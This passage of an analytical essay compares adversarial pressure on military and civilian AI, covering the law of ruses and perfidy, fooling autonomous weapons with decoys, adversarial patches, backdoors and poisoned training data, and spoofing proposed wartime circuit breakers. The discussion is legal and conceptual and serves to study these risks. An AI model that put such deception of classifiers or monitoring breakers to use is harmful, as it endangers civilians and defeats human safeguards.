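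Civilian defenders are probably faster where one company runs the service, because they see more attacks and can update everything at once. Civilian attackers are faster too. Someone editing a banned video can try again in minutes, while a change to a long-range drone takes weeks. Ukrainian and Russian drone makers may adapt about as fast as some software companies, but they reached that speed during a war, and an army at peace has much less reason to hurry. The speed of adaptation is therefore weak evidence that military AI faces more adversarial pressure.

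At least at the start of a war, military and civilian AI differ more in how much an adversary can surprise them than in how fast it adapts. A fraud detector that performed well last month will probably do reasonably well this month, because most of the thieves are still the same people using similar methods. A targeting model's good record in exercises is weaker evidence, since the enemy may have hidden its best methods. The advantage of surprise shrinks as the fighting goes on. That fits Maurin's hypothesis about decoys, because once a classifier has encountered a false signature, developers can train it on confirmed examples. In a long war both armies use up the methods they had hidden, and being able to produce the next change sooner becomes a bigger advantage.

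## Are military opponents free of limits that bind civilian attackers?

Several features of war are harder to find in civilian life than surprise, which thieves also use. Soldiers may legally deceive each other, while fraud and hacking are crimes. Nobody can order both sides of a war to stop. An army can't shut out its enemy by closing an account, and the enemy can destroy a sensor that it fails to fool. Any one of these would be a difference in kind if every combat system faced it and no civilian system did.

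### Ruses, perfidy and fraud

The main treaty rule on deception in war is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, agreed in 1977. *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), permits *ruses*, which include camouflage, mock operations, misinformation and decoys such as an inflatable tank that draws a missile. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law of war requires them to protect someone, intending to betray that belief. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by waving a white flag and then shooting the people who come out to accept the surrender.

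According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the ban on perfidy does not cover deception that destroys only property. For example, using a fake ambulance to lure a drone into a trap that wrecks the drone but hurts nobody isn't perfidy under Article 37. A red cross on the ambulance would still break Article 38, which forbids misuse of the emblem.

Striped trucks, tyres on bombers' wings and wooden rocket launchers are all ruses, and a soldier commits no crime by making them. A card thief can go to prison for a single false payment. But this difference affects adversarial pressure only if the threat of prison deters people. Roughly, a fraud is worth attempting when

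expected gain > cost + chance of punishment × penalty.

Suppose a fraud brings in $5,000 on average and costs $500, and the thief would pay $200,000 to avoid the sentence. The fraud is worth attempting if the chance of punishment is below 4,500 ÷ 200,000, or about 2 percent. Thieves whose country won't extradite them can treat the chance as close to zero. Russia's constitution, for example, forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. The police operation against malware in May 2025 led to 20 arrest warrants, but a warrant is of little use if the suspect never goes abroad. Spies who hack from their own country are at least as safe. Some people who attack civilian AI don't break the law, such as contestants whom a company pays to jailbreak its model.

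Soldiers also have to follow rules that criminals ignore. A scammer might pose as a hospital, but an army may not paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, even if that would be the surest way to protect the truck from a drone trained to spare ambulances. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes perfidious use of the emblem as a war crime.

Armies sometimes use deception that may be illegal. Zagaris (2026), in *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, describes how the US used a secret military aircraft painted to look civilian in a September 2025 attack on a boat, killing eleven people. Whether this was perfidy depends partly on whether the law of war applied to the strike.

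Fear of escalation can restrain an army more than law does. A government has little to gain from making a nuclear rival's warning system report missiles that aren't there, because the rival might fire back. Criminals have a milder version of this fear. In 2021, an attack using software from the ransomware group DarkSide led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline, and the group then said it would start checking its customers' targets.

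### Can anyone betray a machine?

Perfidy depends on the enemy's belief, so the rule is hard to apply when the enemy's software makes the decision. Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. An AI system classifies it as medical, and a second system accepts the classification and holds its fire. No human is deceived, because none looks at the convoy. The convoy then releases attack drones that kill the defenders.

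In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) preferred to read Article 37 as protecting only people from betrayal, since a machine merely carries out its programming. The article about the convoy, which he co-wrote two years later, argues more broadly that the ban already applies if someone deliberately triggers a system's lawful restraint and then exploits it to harm people.

The argument rests on what the authors call a compliance paradox: the more reliably a weapon spares ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. If the law allowed such imitation, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the red cross. This makes the broader reading more convincing, because the wounded lose their protection whether a person or a program stops relying on the emblem. But the narrower reading is closer to the treaty's wording, which refers to an adversary's "confidence"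 and to leading "him to believe" something.

Adversarial patches make intent harder to prove. A signal that sounds like noise to a person could make a model output the label "medical convoy". Kwik distinguishes an army that wants the enemy's model to label its soldiers "medic" from one that will accept any label except "soldier". The second army might get "medic" by accident, and often wouldn't know because it can't see the model's output.

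### When a fooled weapon hits civilians

Kwik also describes an army that causes an enemy's autonomous weapon to mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of the army's soldiers. Lawyers disagree about which side attacked the shoppers, the one that owns the weapon or the one that caused the mistake.

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A deceptive pattern on a handbag isn't violent, but lawyers increasingly judge acts by their effects, so hacking can count as an attack. Attackers must check that their targets are military, take precautions, and call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. If the deception is not an attack, the deceiver must still take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh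 the expected harm to them against the military gain.

No treaty deals specifically with deceiving AI. Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual, a non-binding set of rules that a group of experts published in 2020. Under its rule on hacked weapons, whoever seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use. The commentary also covers partial interference, which is closer to fooling a model.

| What the deceiver does | Oslo Manual | Kwik |
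|---|---|---|
| Makes the weapon fire at targets the deceiver has chosen | Deceiver has an attacker's duties | Attack by the deceiver |
| Intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately | Deceiver has an attacker's duties | Attack by the deceiver |
| Only foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately | Attacker's duties stay with the weapon's owner | Attack by the deceiver, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |

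They disagree only in the last row. William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik discusses, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing. In his view, someone who knocks a missile off course without choosing where it lands has not made it their own weapon. Kwik gives more weight to what the deceiver could foresee, because the weapon's owner often can't detect a computed pattern until the weapon has fired. Under Kwik's test, a backdoor is most likely to count as an attack because the deceiver controls when it takes effect. Poisoned training data is less likely to count, since the deceiver may not know where or when the enemy will use the model. Hiding soldiers from a weapon normally isn't an attack, because it makes the weapon less likely to fire.

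Corn (2026), a former US Army lawyer, is more sceptical in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*. He thinks it is much harder to show that misleading an enemy amounts to controlling its weapons. He compares AI deception with the dummy parachutists that the Allies dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. He also warns that treating deception as control might release the weapon's owner from its duty to protect civilians.

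Kwik answers that the weapon's owner keeps its duties even when the deceiver counts as the attacker, but only for tricks the owner could foresee and identify. That meets much of Corn's objection. It also suggests treating ordinary decoys differently from hidden patterns. Any army can expect decoys and should check for them. But if nobody could have detected the pattern on the handbag, holding only the owner responsible would do little to protect the shoppers.

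The location of the victims may also matter. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* considers a state that hacks an incoming missile. Redirecting it into a civilian neighbourhood in the enemy's country would be an unlawful attack, but redirecting it into one on the state's own side would not be an "attack", because the act isn't directed against the adversary. By the same reasoning, an army that sets out decoys beside its own villages isn't attacking the villagers, even if it expects missiles to land there. The army would still have a duty to protect them from the dangers of military operations.

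Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) points out another gap in the law of war: states would mostly poison data in peacetime, when that law doesn't yet apply, and harm during a later war doesn't bring the earlier act under it. A corrupted dataset may therefore escape the rules that camouflage has to follow, despite being much harder to detect.

None of these views would forbid a decoy in an empty field. If Kwik's view were accepted, it would mainly restrict tricks that cause false positives near civilians.

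### Nobody to call "time out"

Scharre contrasts markets, where regulators can impose a halt, with war, where there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". The flash crash of May 2010 shows how useful a halt can be. In the 13 minutes before 2:45 p.m., one seller's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds, without the exchange having to find out who was responsible or whether anyone was attacking the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers returned after the pause and prices stabilised, even though the seller's program kept running until 2:51.

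Regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares. Under rules approved that June, a share that moved 10 percent within five minutes would stop trading on all US exchanges for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Scharre writes that these circuit breakers trip a handful of times on an average day and that they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

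It remains disputed whether the crash involved an attack. The enforcement chief of the US futures regulator said Navinder Sarao, the London trader charged in 2015, was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that helped cause it. Fortune (2016) describes a millisecond-by-millisecond study of the trading that found it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, but his plea doesn't settle how much effect they had. If they had little effect, the crash is an example of rival programs interacting badly, and the circuit breaker protects against accidents more than against attackers.

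Most civilian AI doesn't have an arbiter either. Nobody can order all spammers to pause. An email provider can switch off its own service, as an army can ground its own drones, but neither can make its opponents stop. A stock exchange is unusual because it can halt trading for everyone at once. So Scharre's contrast holds between war and regulated markets, but not between military and civilian AI in general.

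*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes circuit breakers for war, similar to those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Treaties would require every AI weapon to include one. It would trip when a measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or fronts, rose too fast, and offensive action would then pause or slow while surveillance continued. The paper acknowledges that battlefields lack an exchange's central control, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without tripping the breaker.

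The breaker would also be a new target for deception. A losing army could fake signs of escalation to force a pause, and a winning army could hide them to avoid one. An exchange has less of this problem because it records every trade itself, whereas each side in a war would have to rely partly on sensors that the other was trying to fool.

### Shutting the opponent out

A company that runs a service can close an attacker's account, limit how fast it sends requests and sometimes undo the damage. These measures raise the cost of an attack even when the attacker comes back. Suppose an attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and the company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts. The attacker needs about 100 attempts for each success, and so about five accounts. If each costs $10 to set up, then

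100 ÷ 20 × $10 = $50 per success.

Closing accounts after five attempts instead would raise the cost to $200 without making the model harder to fool. This defence is weaker against rich attackers. Alibaba, for example, moved its traffic to new accounts after a ban.

An army has no comparable way to stop an enemy from altering what its drones see. Anyone in a field can put a net over a truck, and the camera's images aren't tied to an account that identifies that person. An army also can't reverse a missile strike as a bank can reverse a payment.

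The maker of a driverless car has the same problem, because it doesn't own the street and can't stop a passer-by from sticking tape on a sign. Civilian ships and airliners receive open satellite signals that anyone with a transmitter can imitate. Even a company that runs its own service can't always undo an error. For example, it can't make someone forget dangerous instructions they got from a jailbroken chatbot.

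Armies do control some of their channels. They encrypt navigation signals, use secret codes to identify friendly aircraft and run planning software on closed networks. SpaceX blocked Russian users from Starlink in the middle of a war, which had much the same effect as closing an account. The bigger difference is between systems that accept input through a controlled connection and systems that observe the open world. Nearly all combat sensors are of the second type, and so are driverless cars.

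An army can also use force against its attackers. A powerful jammer, for example, gives away its position by transmitting, so the other side can find and destroy it. Companies may not use force, though they can block an attacker, as a bank does with a card tester.

### Destroying the sensor

A military opponent can also use force, and destroying part of a system can make the rest easier to fool. For example, the median of five sensor readings can withstand an attacker who controls two of the sensors. If the attacker destroys one of the other three, two false readings and two true ones remain, and the system can no longer tell which pair is correct. If the attacker destroys a second of those three, the false readings are in the majority.

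Cutting a data link can have a similar effect by removing the person who would have noticed a mistake. A drone that loses contact with its operator must either give up or rely on its own model, so a decoy that wouldn't have fooled the operator may now work. Killing the operator has the same effect. A hacker can also disconnect a sensor by flooding its connection with traffic, but the owner can usually restore the connection, whereas a wrecked radar may take months to replace.

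Physical attacks on civilian AI are rarer but do happen. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and in February 2024 a crowd there set one on fire. The cones exploited the cars' cautious design, so a cheap object was enough to stop a working system. Force is much less useful to a thief trying to get past a bank's fraud detector, since wrecking the bank's computers would also stop the payment.

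War can bring far greater force against civilian systems. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a commercial data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. It adds that this doesn't mean these strikes were lawful. Because commercial data centres serve many customers at once, an army's targeting software could run in the same building as a bank's fraud detector, and one missile could destroy both.
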